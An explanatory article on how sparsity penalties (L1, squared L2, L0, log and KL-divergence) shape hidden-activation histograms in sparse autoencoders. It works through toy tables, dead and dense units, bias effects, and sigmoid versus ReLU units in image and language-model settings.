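# How sparsity penalties shape the distribution of hidden activations in sparse autoencoders

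## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what do its activation histograms show?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input by passing it through a middle layer of units, called the hidden layer. Researchers are usually interested in the state of that layer, and use the copy mainly to measure error during training. In a sparse autoencoder, most hidden units should also stay at or near zero on any one input. Researchers took up such networks in the late 2000s, largely for images. Since about 2023 they have also trained them on vectors of numbers taken from inside language models, to find out what those models represent.

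The usual way to enforce the rule is a sparsity penalty, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. Changing the penalty changes the distribution of the units' outputs, called activations, which is naturally shown as a histogram. At least three different histograms are possible, and they can give quite different impressions of the same network.

### Copying under a constraint

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, a review of the field, describe an autoencoder as a pair of functions. The encoder turns an input vector x into a vector h of activations, one number per hidden unit. The decoder turns h into a reconstruction x̂. Each step normally multiplies by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the bias) and then applies a fixed function to every number separately:

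$$h = s(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = t(W'h + b')$$

A unit's pre-activation is its value before the function s acts on it. The reconstruction error is the gap between x and x̂, usually the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². Training adjusts both sets of weights together, in many small steps that lower this error.

A small hidden layer makes the task hard enough to be useful. *Sparse autoencoder*, Ng's 2011 lecture notes for a Stanford course, gives the example of a 10 × 10 image patch (100 pixel values) and 50 hidden units. Compressing 100 values into 50 would be very difficult if the pixels were random and independent, but real pixels correlate with their neighbours, and the network can use those correlations to compress the patch.

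With 200 hidden units, the autoencoder no longer has to compress its 100-pixel input. It could copy the input perfectly by using 100 of the units to carry one pixel each. Bengio and colleagues note that any network with a hidden layer larger than its input may simply duplicate the input and extract nothing from it. A large layer can still be useful. In *Sparse Filtering*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues give the example of describing a picture by the objects in it, since many objects could appear but only a few do at any one time. Such a code needs many units but uses only a few for each picture, so the limit has to be on how many are active.

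Hence the general form of the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average over inputs of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 \; + \; \lambda \times \text{penalty}(h)$$

The penalty rises as the activations become less sparse, and its weight, λ, sets how strongly training favors sparsity over accuracy. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same template for representation learning in general, with one term for what the code must preserve and a weighted term for the structure it must have. The sparsity constraints it lists include L1, which is the sum of the absolute values of the activations on an input, and a target for each unit's average activation. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active units directly.

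### Sigmoid units and ReLU units

Ng's autoencoder uses the sigmoid function in both steps:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sigma(W'h + b'), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Every activation therefore lies between 0 and 1. Ng informally calls a unit active when its output is close to 1 and inactive when it is close to 0. The penalty, weighted by β, compares each unit's average activation over the training set with a small target, such as 0.05. The λ in Ng's notes multiplies a separate term, unrelated to sparsity, that keeps the weights small. In an autoencoder with 100 hidden units trained on 10 × 10 patches of natural images, the units learned to detect edges at different positions and angles.

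The second setting is the language-model SAE, "SAE" being the usual abbreviation for sparse autoencoder. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W(x - b') + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W'h + b', \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The penalty is λ times the L1 norm of h. The decoder applies no function at the end, so the reconstruction is the sum of the units' decoder directions (the columns of W′), each scaled by its unit's activation, plus the constant b′. *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on text-retrieval models, starts from essentially the same loss.

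ReLU and sigmoid units differ in two ways that affect a histogram of their activations. A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever its pre-activation is negative, while a sigmoid unit's output is always above zero (a pre-activation of −5 still gives about 0.007). A sigmoid activation also cannot exceed 1, whereas a ReLU activation has no upper limit, so its size depends on the scale of the input and the length of the decoder direction. Halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but shifts the histogram. Bricken and colleagues prevent this rescaling by fixing every decoder direction at length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, let the lengths vary and multiply each activation by the length of its direction, both in the penalty and when they report activations.

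Single neurons in a language model often respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. Language-model SAEs are an attempt to recover those directions. One unit Bricken and colleagues found responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) but 81% of the tokens on which that unit is active.

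Researchers disagree about whether models need to be decomposed this way. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that reading neurons this way can guarantee a complete picture. Four months before the essay, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool.

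### Three histograms from one table

All three histograms come from the same table, which has a row for each unit and a column for each input. Here is a toy version for a ReLU autoencoder with 4 units and 5 inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Mean activation | Firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Unit B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
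| Unit C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Unit D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **L0** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | | |
| **L1** | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 | | |

L0 is the number of units with a nonzero activation on an input. It averages 1.6 here, and L1 averages 4.

The pooled activation histogram combines all 20 activations. Twelve are 0, two are 1, three are 2, and the values 3, 4 and 5 occur once each. The histogram has a tall bar at zero and a thin tail to the right, so the code looks sparse.

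The unit-mean histogram plots the average of each row, which gives one value per unit: 0, 1, 1 and 2. The bar at zero now contains only one unit, so the plot doesn't show that most of the table's entries are zero. Units B and C also have the same mean, although C fires twice as often as B.

The frequency histogram ignores the sizes of activations. A unit's firing frequency is the fraction of inputs on which its activation is above zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores SAEs on artificial data with known answers, uses the same test for firing. The four firing frequencies here are 0%, 20%, 40% and 100%. This small network is odd in that one unit never fires and another fires on every input.

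The frequency histogram as it stands is useless for sigmoid units because their activations are always above zero. Every unit therefore fires on every input, and L0 always equals the number of units. This is a good reason for work on sigmoid autoencoders to use average activations, and for work on language models, where the autoencoder's activations can be exactly zero, to count firings.

Activations in real language-model SAEs are far sparser than in the toy table. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and on average fewer than 300 units were active on a token. The average unit in the largest SAE therefore fired on fewer than one token in 110,000. A pooled histogram of that SAE's activations would be almost entirely a bar at zero, and Templeton and colleagues leave out the zeros when they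 plot the activations of individual units. Frequencies are plotted on a logarithmic axis so that one in a hundred and one in a million are both visible.

The average of the frequency histogram adds no information beyond L0, because mean firing frequency always equals mean L0 divided by the number of units (1.6 / 4 = 40% in the toy table). In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), for example, 32 of 4,096 units are active at a time, so the mean frequency is 0.78%. The histogram does show how frequencies spread around that mean, especially for the units that fire least and most often.

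At the low end are dead units, which never or almost never fire. The number of tokens used to identify them is a matter of convention. The text-to-speech paper uses 1 million tokens, Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses the most recent 10 million training inputs. The choice matters because some units fire very rarely. Bricken and colleagues show a frequency histogram with two humps, one of them around one token in 10 million. If firings were independent, a unit with that frequency would have about a 90% chance of looking dead on 1 million tokens and about a 37% chance on 10 million. Units that never fire are also easy to overlook because a frequency of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, so they must be counted separately.

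The number of dead units can be large. By the 10-million-token test, Templeton and colleagues found roughly 2% of units dead in their smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The share also depends on the data. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same recipe gave almost no dead units on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

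Dense units sit at the high end. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, draw the line at a firing frequency of 10%, and others often do the same. (The toy table is too small for this threshold, since a unit that fires once in five inputs is already at 20%.)

Dead units make the pooled histogram look sparser than the live units are. In the toy table, unit D supplies five of the twelve zeros. Removing it lowers the share of zeros from 60% to 47% without changing what the network does. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) contains the same warning that a code can be sparse merely because most of its units are dead.

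### Sparse for each input, or sparse for each unit

Ngiam and colleagues use a table of the same kind to distinguish two meanings of "sparse". A code is sparse per input (population sparsity) if few units are active in each column, and sparse per unit (lifetime sparsity) if few entries are active in each row. Both terms come from neuroscience. They add a third property, high dispersal, which means that all units are about equally active overall.

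Shuffling the toy table shows how much the activations per unit can change while the activations per input stay fixed, and vice versa. First, we move activations between units but keep each on its own input, so that every unit fires on two inputs. Then we slide each unit's two activations along its row until they all sit on inputs 1 and 2.

| | Original | Spread over units | Bunched on two inputs |
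|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros among the 20 activations | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Unit means | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.6, 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.6, 1, 1, 1.4 |
| Firing frequencies | 0%, 20%, 40%, 100% | 40% for every unit | 40% for every unit |
| L0 on inputs 1 to 5 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average L0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pooled histogram is the same in all three cases. The frequency histogram changes after the first shuffle, which removes the always-on unit and the dead one. The second shuffle leaves all three histograms and average L0 unchanged. It shows up only in the L0 of individual inputs, because two inputs now activate every unit and the other three activate none.

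The first shuffle has a close parallel in trained networks. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), three kinds of SAE all have an L0 of 32 but differ in how often their units fire. The median firing frequency is 0.24% for the paper's own gradient-based design, 0.43% for the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of units active, and 1.10% for a design trained "end to end". The gradient-based SAE also has the most units firing on over 10% of tokens, despite having the lowest median.

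Training rules can enforce sparsity for each unit across inputs or for each input across units. Ng's target applies to each unit's average activation over the training set, so Ngiam and colleagues class sparse autoencoders among the methods that optimise sparsity per unit. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) enforces per-unit sparsity more directly, keeping only the largest few percent of each unit's activations across a batch of images and setting the rest to zero. Every unit is therefore active on some image in every batch, which prevents dead units. TopK instead guarantees the L0 of every input, but the same units could be active each time.

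ReLU activations are never negative, so the average L1 is the table's total divided by the number of inputs (20 / 5 = 4), and neither shuffle changes it.

Ngiam and colleagues argue that sparsity per input and high dispersal are enough to produce sparsity per unit. If most entries in the table are zero and the zeros fall evenly across the rows, each row must contain many of them. The reverse does not hold, as the bunched table shows, and something similar has occurred in practice. A commentary that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper describes an autoencoder, trained by the commentary's author, in which more than half of the units fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. On one input, 95% of those rare units fired at once.

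## Can a penalty tell a few strongly active units from many weakly active ones?

A sparsity penalty reduces all the activations on an input to a single number. Depending on its formula, it can give two very different codes the same number, or give the less sparse code a lower one.

### One input, three codes

Suppose the input vector and every decoder direction have length 1. A single unit whose direction matches the input can reconstruct it with an activation of 1. Ten duplicate units that share this direction can do so with activations of 0.1 each. Ten units at right angles to one another can do so with activations of 1/√10 ≈ 0.316 each, if the input is an equal mix of their directions. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so only the penalty can differ. Squared L2 here means the sum of the squared activations.

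| | One unit at 1 | Ten duplicates at 0.1 | Ten perpendicular units at 0.316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| L0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Squared L2 is lower when activation is spread across duplicates, with n duplicates having 1/n the penalty of a single unit. L1 is the same for the single unit and the duplicates, so it provides no reason to merge or create duplicates, but it more than triples for the ten perpendicular units. L0 is ten times higher for either group of ten than for the single unit.

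The tie under L1 is fragile. Suppose each of the ten directions makes an angle φ with the input and their sideways parts cancel. Each unit then needs an activation of 1/(10 cos φ), which gives

$$\text{L1} = \frac{1}{\cos\varphi}, \qquad \text{squared L2} = \frac{1}{10\cos^2\varphi}$$

If ten units' directions are each 10° from the direction of a single well-aimed unit, their total L1 penalty is 1.015 times that unit's, and at 30° it is 1.155 times. The single unit therefore has the lower L1 penalty as soon as the ten directions differ at all. The ten units have the lower squared L2 penalty until the angle reaches about 72°, where their directions are perpendicular to one another.

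Often no single unit points along the input, so the network has to combine several. Lewicki and Sejnowski illustrated this case with points in a plane and three available directions, one more than necessary. The exact code with the smallest squared L2 norm is a linear function of the input and generally activates all three units. Finding the exact code with the smallest L1 norm is a linear programme, which in a plane always has a solution with at most two nonzero activations.

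L0 counts active units, so it can separate one active unit from ten, but not ten equal units from one strong unit and nine faint ones. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) proposes a "Robin Hood" test, in which moving activity from a large activation to a smaller one, without reversing their order, should make a code count as less sparse. When the activations 0, 1, 3, 5 become 0, 2, 3, 4, L1 stays at 9 and L0 stays at 3, so both fail the test. Squared L2 falls from 35 to 29, so penalizing it would favor the less sparse code. Of the 15 measures the paper compares, only the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, passes all six of its tests. The tanh function, which some language-model SAEs use in their penalty, passes the Robin Hood test.

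### Exact zeros and small leftovers

Training follows slopes, so the slope of a penalty matters more than its value. Take one unit and suppose that reconstruction alone would give it an activation of β. Adding a penalty changes the best activation h to whatever minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - h)^2 + \lambda \times \text{penalty}(h)$$

The table gives the solutions for λ = 0.2. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used the penalty in the last row for images in 1996.

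| Penalty | Slope near zero | Slope at large h | β = 0.1 becomes | β = 0.5 becomes | β = 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2: h² | fades to 0 | keeps growing | 0.071 | 0.36 | 1.43 |
| L1: h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| L0: 1 if h > 0 | a jump at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| log(1 + h²) | fades to 0 | fades to 0 | 0.072 | 0.37 | 1.83 |

*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) treats the slope of the penalty as a force that pulls an activation towards zero. Under L1 the force is constant, so a weak activation goes all the way to zero and stays there. Under squared L2 the force weakens as the activation shrinks, so a nonzero activation β becomes β/(1 + 2λ), which is never zero, however large λ is. The book compares L1 to a weight hanging from a spring, which touches the ground if it is heavy enough, and squared L2 to a second spring, which can never pull the first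 one all the way to the ground.

Cutting an activation by a fixed amount lowers squared L2 more when the activation is large. Going from 1 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.19, while going from 0.1 to 0 lowers it by only 0.01. L1 falls by 0.1 in both cases. *Statistical physics and approximate message-passing algorithms for sparse linear estimation problems* (2015) concludes from such a comparison that L2 actively prevents sparsity, while L1 mostly just does not prevent it.

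L0 either keeps an activation unchanged or removes it, and with λ = 0.2 the cut-off is √(2λ) ≈ 0.63. The penalty is flat except for a jump at zero, so it provides no gradient for training. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes some language-model SAEs that use L0 anyway, which requires a substitute for the missing gradient.

*Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* (Fan and Li, 2001) gives the general rule for regression coefficients, and the one-unit problem above has the same form. A penalty produces exact zeros if h + λ × slope(h) stays above some positive number for every h > 0, because the solution is then h = 0 for any β below that number. For L1 that number is λ. Squared L2 and log(1 + h²) have no such number, because both h and λ × slope(h) approach zero as h does. For the solution to also change continuously with β, without a jump like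 the one at L0's cut-off, the penalty needs a kink at zero.

Among penalties of the form |h| raised to a power, only L1 gives both exact zeros and continuity. However, it also lowers every surviving activation by λ, an effect called shrinkage. Fan and Li's penalty avoids shrinking strong activations because its slope starts equal to L1's and falls to zero at 3.7λ.

In practice, exact zeros also require a mechanism that can produce them, because gradient descent moves in finite steps and tends to hover around zero without landing on it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this problem for the weights of a classifier. An L1 term in the loss leaves weights near zero, whereas a separate step that subtracts a constant after each update, stopping at zero, makes them exactly zero. In a ReLU autoencoder, the activation function produces the exact zeros.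 The L1 penalty keeps pushing at full strength until the pre-activation drops below zero and the unit switches off. Sigmoid units have no such cut-off, so even with L1 their histogram has many values near zero but none at exactly zero.

### Olshausen and Field's penalty

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether sparsity alone could explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Their method, sparse coding, has a decoder but no encoder. For each image patch, an optimiser searches for the activations that minimise squared error plus a penalty on each activation h, where h may be negative. They divided h by a scaling constant and tried the penalties log(1 + h²), |h| and −exp(−h²), which all gave qualitatively similar results.

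Their argument for these penalties compares codes of equal length. If n > 1 activations equally share a squared length of r², the log penalty is n log(1 + r²/n), which is always larger than the penalty for a single activation, log(1 + r²). With r² = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for the single unit and 0.95 for the ten perpendicular units.

The ten duplicates, however, have a total log penalty of only 0.10. For small h, log(1 + h²) is almost the same as h², so it has the same weakness as squared L2. If every activation is ten times larger, the order reverses, with a penalty of 4.6 for one unit at 10 and 6.9 for ten duplicates at 1. Whether the log penalty favours a few strong units over many weak duplicates therefore depends on how large the activations are relative to the scaling constant. With ten duplicates, it starts to favour the single unit when that unit's activation is about seven times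 the constant. Hurley and Rickard note more generally that the log measure enforces sparsity beyond some range but spreads out the energy of small components.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 decoder directions on 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. They adjusted the lengths of the directions so that every unit's activations had the same variance, which prevented training from lowering the penalty by rescaling the activations. Most of the learned directions were localised, oriented patterns like those that cortical cells respond to.

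The pooled activation histogram had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The histogram's entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are, was 4.0 bits, compared with 4.6 for random directions. Its kurtosis, which is high when a histogram has a narrow peak and long tails, was 20, compared with 7.0. Both histograms come from the same penalty at the same strength, so the rise in kurtosis shows the effect of learning directions that suit the images, not the effect of the penalty by itself.

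Each penalty corresponds to an assumed probability distribution over activations. Olshausen and Field's *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996) pairs log(1 + h²) with a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, and |h| with an exponential one. The actual activations need not match the assumed distribution. Olshausen and Millman (1999), in *Learning sparse codes with a mixture-of-Gaussians prior*, plotted one unit's activations under the Cauchy penalty and found that the Cauchy distribution fit them poorly. The unit was either nearly zero or clearly active, with a continuous range of values when active.

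They then let the method learn the distribution from the images as a mixture of bell curves. One run started from a deliberately non-sparse mixture of three curves with different centres, but the curves still moved to a common centre and formed a sparse distribution. So a peak at zero comes partly from the natural images, not entirely from the penalty.

### What the penalty does to the bias

Sparse coding chooses activations separately for each input. An autoencoder computes them with the same weights and biases for every input, so a penalty can make the activations sparse only by changing those parameters. In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit and colleagues ask when this happens. They define sparsity per unit.

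The analysis assumes inputs with mean zero and equal, uncorrelated variance in every dimension. A unit without a bias then has a mean pre-activation of zero. It can be off most of the time only if the few inputs that switch it on do so very strongly, and the limit on the length of its weight vector caps how strongly they can. A negative bias removes this difficulty by lowering every pre-activation. If pre-activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a ReLU unit fires on 50% of inputs when the mean pre-activation is 0, on 16% when it is −1 and on 2.3% when it is −2.

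Their central theorem is that a training step lowers the average pre-activation if λ times the penalty's slope with respect to the bias exceeds a bound on the opposing slope of the reconstruction error. A second theorem is that a lower pre-activation makes a unit more likely to be off if the activation function never decreases and levels off at zero for very negative values, as ReLU and sigmoid do. Tanh levels off at −1, so a very negative pre-activation gives a strong negative output.

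Any penalty that increases with a unit's average activation can push the bias down in this way. L1 is such a penalty when units are never negative. The classic penalty for deviating from a target average activation is another when the target is zero, because it then equals −log(1 − average), which is close to the average when the average is small.

Slightly raising a ReLU unit's bias raises its activation only on inputs where the unit fires, so the slope of the average L1 penalty with respect to the bias is the unit's firing frequency. For squared L2, the slope is twice the unit's average activation. Both penalties therefore push the bias down, but the push from squared L2 weakens as the activations get smaller.

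Arpit and colleagues tested the predictions with 1,000 hidden units on handwritten digits and on patches of small colour photographs. One test used contractive autoencoders, which penalise how sensitive the activations are to small changes in the input. For a ReLU unit with weights of fixed length, this sensitivity is constant while the unit fires and zero otherwise, so a small change in bias has almost no effect on it. The theory predicts that a larger λ won't make these units sparser, and it didn't. Sigmoid units under the same penalty became steadily sparser as λ rose.

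For some designs, the trends became unpredictable when the weights could change length. In denoising autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a clean input from a noisy copy, ReLU units with fixed-length weights reached an average firing frequency of about 5% before the number of dead units began to rise. When the weights could change length, the average never fell below 10%.

The theorems give sufficient conditions, but they rest on assumptions about the data that a language model's internal vectors may not meet, and the experiments cover only images. Together they are good evidence that the bias is the main route to sparsity, but we can't use them to predict how sparse a given network will be.

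### Two units with the same average

Consider two ReLU units that both have an average activation of 0.1.

| | Steady unit | Rare unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 on every input | 1 on one input in ten, otherwise 0 |
| Average activation (also average L1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average squared activation | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Firing frequency | 100% | 10% |

The unit-mean histogram puts both units in the same bar, but only the rarely active one fits the usual idea of a sparse code, in which a unit is silent on most inputs and fires strongly when its preferred structure appears. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) traces this idea to Field. A network of only steady units could have a very low average activation without being sparse.

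The L1 penalty is the same for both units, but its gradient on the bias is ten times as large for the steady unit, because that unit fires ten times as often. The reconstruction gradient opposes it on the same inputs, so L1 alone doesn't determine the final bias, but equal penalties can still have different effects in training. The squared L2 penalty is a tenth as large for the steady unit.

Counting firings of sigmoid units requires an arbitrary threshold. Arpit and colleagues call a sigmoid unit active above 0.1. By that rule, a unit that outputs 0.1 on every input counts as dead, while one that outputs 0.11 on every input counts as always active.

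The Rolls–Tovée ratio, from neuroscience, needs no threshold. It divides the square of the average activation by the average squared activation, which gives 1 for the steady unit and 0.1 for the rare one. Multiplying all activations by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, as with the Hoyer penalty used in some SAEs. But the ratio does need activations of varying size. Ramos and colleagues point out that such measures give every code the same score when each code has the same number of units at 1 and the rest at 0.

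## What do the weight and target of an average-activation penalty do to the histogram?

The steady unit and the rare unit above both have an average activation of 0.1, and the classic penalty for sigmoid autoencoders depends only on that average. The target activation ρ is the average that every unit should have, and it sets the centre of the histogram of unit means. The penalty weight β sets how much a departure from the target adds to the loss, and therefore how tightly the unit means cluster around ρ. The shape of the pooled activation histogram also depends on other factors.

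### The penalty and its slope

For each hidden unit, Ng takes the average activation ρ̂ over the whole training set and adds β times this quantity to the loss:

$$\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho) = \rho \log\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The two distributions here are coin flips, one that lands heads with probability ρ and one that lands heads with probability ρ̂. The penalty is zero when ρ̂ = ρ, rises on both sides, and goes to infinity as ρ̂ approaches 0 or 1. Its slope is

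$$-\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho} + \frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho} = \frac{\hat\rho - \rho}{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)}$$

The table gives values for a target of 0.1, with the squared difference (ρ̂ − ρ)² as a simpler alternative.

| Average activation ρ̂ | KL penalty | KL slope | Squared difference | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.144 | −9.1 | 0.008 | −0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.021 | −1.05 | 0.003 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
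| 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.625 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Ng writes that many penalties would give reasonable results. In his textbook *Hands-On Machine Learning with Scikit-Learn, Keras, and TensorFlow* (2019), Géron prefers KL to the squared difference because KL has much stronger gradients. The table shows this, especially below the target. The KL slope is almost six times as steep for a unit that averages 0.01 as for one that averages 0.5, even though 0.01 is much closer to the target.

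The formula only works for activations between 0 and 1, since an average above 1 would require the logarithm of a negative number. Tanh units range from −1 to 1, and Ng counts one as inactive when its output is close to −1, so a target has to be rescaled to mean the same thing for them. R4DS's *Sparse autoencoders*, a page of study notes, trains 100 tanh units with an average activation of −0.1. On the sigmoid's scale that corresponds to 0.45, which is near the midpoint and so not very sparse.

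### Where a unit settles

The penalty competes with the reconstruction error. Suppose that raising one unit's average activation lowers the reconstruction error at a rate g, so that an increase of 0.01 lowers the error by 0.01g. Training stops moving the unit when the two slopes cancel:

$$\beta\,\frac{\hat\rho-\rho}{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)} = g$$

Near the target, ρ̂(1 − ρ̂) is almost the same as ρ(1 − ρ), which gives

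$$\hat\rho \approx \rho + \frac{g\,\rho(1-\rho)}{\beta}$$

With a target of 0.1, the unit therefore settles about 0.09 × g/β above the target. Doubling the weight β halves this distance. If the penalty is the squared difference instead, the distance is g/(2β), which is 5.6 times as large for the same weight.

The approximation is good only for small departures. Solving the first equation exactly, with g held constant, gives these values.

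| g/β | −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate average | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.109 | 0.145 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Exact average | 0.051 | 0.068 | 0.110 | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.585 |

A negative g means that extra activity in the unit makes the reconstruction worse. The exact averages spread much further above the target than below it, because the penalty is steep below the target and shallow above it. A weak penalty should therefore give a histogram of unit means with a sharp left edge and a long right tail. In a real network, g usually falls as the unit becomes more active, since the most useful activity comes first, and this shortens the tail somewhat.

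One reason to expect g to be positive for most units is that a unit can carry more information about the input the more often it is on, up to half the time. A unit that is either fully on or fully off carries at most 0.29 bits per input if it is on 5% of the time, 0.47 bits at 10% and 1 bit at 50%. Most units should therefore end up a little above the target.

The departure from the target is proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), so a smaller target gives a narrower histogram at the same weight. As a fraction of the target, the departure is g(1 − ρ)/β, which is nearly the same for ρ = 0.01 as for ρ = 0.1, so the two histograms would look about equally wide on a logarithmic axis.

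Whether a weight is large depends on how the code measures reconstruction error, because g is in the units of that error. Ng sums half the squared error over the pixels, while Keras, the library Géron uses, averages the error over them. For a 28 × 28 image, averaging rather than summing makes g 784 times smaller, so the weight must also be 784 times smaller to have the same effect.

Géron writes that too high a weight keeps the units close to the target but may prevent the network from reconstructing its inputs properly, while with too low a weight the target has little effect and the network learns nothing interesting. The R4DS notes choose a weight by trying 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and ranking the networks by squared reconstruction error. This ranking will tend to favour a weak penalty, since a strong one restricts the code more.

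### The same average from very different activations

With a target of 0.1, the steady unit (0.1 on every input) and the rare unit (1 on a tenth of inputs, otherwise 0) both have a KL penalty of exactly zero, so only the reconstruction error can favor one over the other. A steady unit adds the same vector to every reconstruction, which the decoder's bias could do just as well, so it carries no information about the input. The reconstruction error therefore favors activations that vary, but it doesn't directly favor ones that switch between 0 and 1. A unit that varies between 0 and 0.3 can also average 0.1.

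The average activation sets some limits on the histogram's shape. Activations can't be negative, so a unit with an average of 0.1 can exceed 0.5 on at most 20% of inputs and 0.9 on at most about 11%. A sigmoid unit's activations also can't exceed 1, whereas a ReLU unit could reach the same average with an activation of 1,000 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest.

In practice the penalty isn't quite neutral between the two units, because most training code doesn't average over all the data. Ng's version does, which requires a pass through the whole training set before each update. Géron uses the average over the current batch, a small random group of inputs, and warns that this average will be inaccurate if the batch is too small.

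Estimating the average activation from small batches favors the less sparse unit, though the advantage shrinks as the batches grow. In a batch of 32 inputs, a rare unit whose true average equals the target of 0.1 fires about three times on average, but sometimes once or six times, and in about 3% of batches never. Each departure from the target incurs a penalty, which is 0.029 for a batch with six firings and 0.050 for a batch with one. For a batch with no firings, the penalty would be infinite if the unit were exactly 0 when off. A sigmoid unit never reaches 0, but one that outputs 0.01 when off still has a penalty of 0.144 on such a batch. The steady unit averages 0.1 in every batch, so it incurs no penalty.

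### What the sigmoid does to the push

Ng adds β times the slope of the penalty to the error signal that backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients) sends to each hidden unit. The code then multiplies the total by the slope of the sigmoid, which is a(1 − a) for an activation a. This slope is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.01 or 0.99. A unit that is too active on average therefore gets the strongest downward push on inputs where its activation is near 0.5, and almost none where it is near 0 or 1.

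Averaging a(1 − a) over the inputs shows what this means for the unit's bias. The average equals ρ̂(1 − ρ̂) minus the variance of the activations, so the downward push on the bias is

$$\beta(\hat\rho-\rho)\left(1 - \frac{\text{variance}}{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)}\right)$$

For a unit with constant activation, the variance is zero and the push is β times the distance between its average and the target, because the steepness of the KL curve at low averages cancels out. For a unit whose activation is always either 0 or 1, the variance takes its largest possible value, ρ̂(1 − ρ̂), and the push vanishes however far its average is from the target.

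Training usually starts from weights close to zero, so at first every activation is near 0.5 and the pooled histogram has a single spike there. Each unit's activation barely changes from input to input, and the penalty pushes it down at close to full strength. As some activations approach 0 and others approach 1, the penalty's push on them weakens. An activation of 0.99 can survive both because the penalty hardly moves it and because it is needed for the reconstruction.

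The factor a(1 − a) also multiplies the reconstruction gradient, so for any single input it changes how fast the activation moves but not the balance between the reconstruction and penalty terms. However, all inputs share the same weights, and inputs with mid-range activations contribute most to each update.

### L1 on sigmoid units has no target

An L1 penalty with weight λ adds λ times each unit's average activation to the loss, so its slope is λ whatever the average is. The average stops falling only where raising it would reduce the reconstruction error at a rate of λ. If a unit's average is 0.01, a KL penalty with a target of 0.1 pushes it up, while L1 still pushes it down.

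Under the KL penalty, a unit that contributes little to the reconstruction still sits near 0.1, because leaving the target would raise the loss. Under L1, it drifts towards zero, more and more slowly because the sigmoid's slope also vanishes there. The histogram of unit means under L1 should start at zero and spread to the right according to how useful the units are, without gathering at any particular value.

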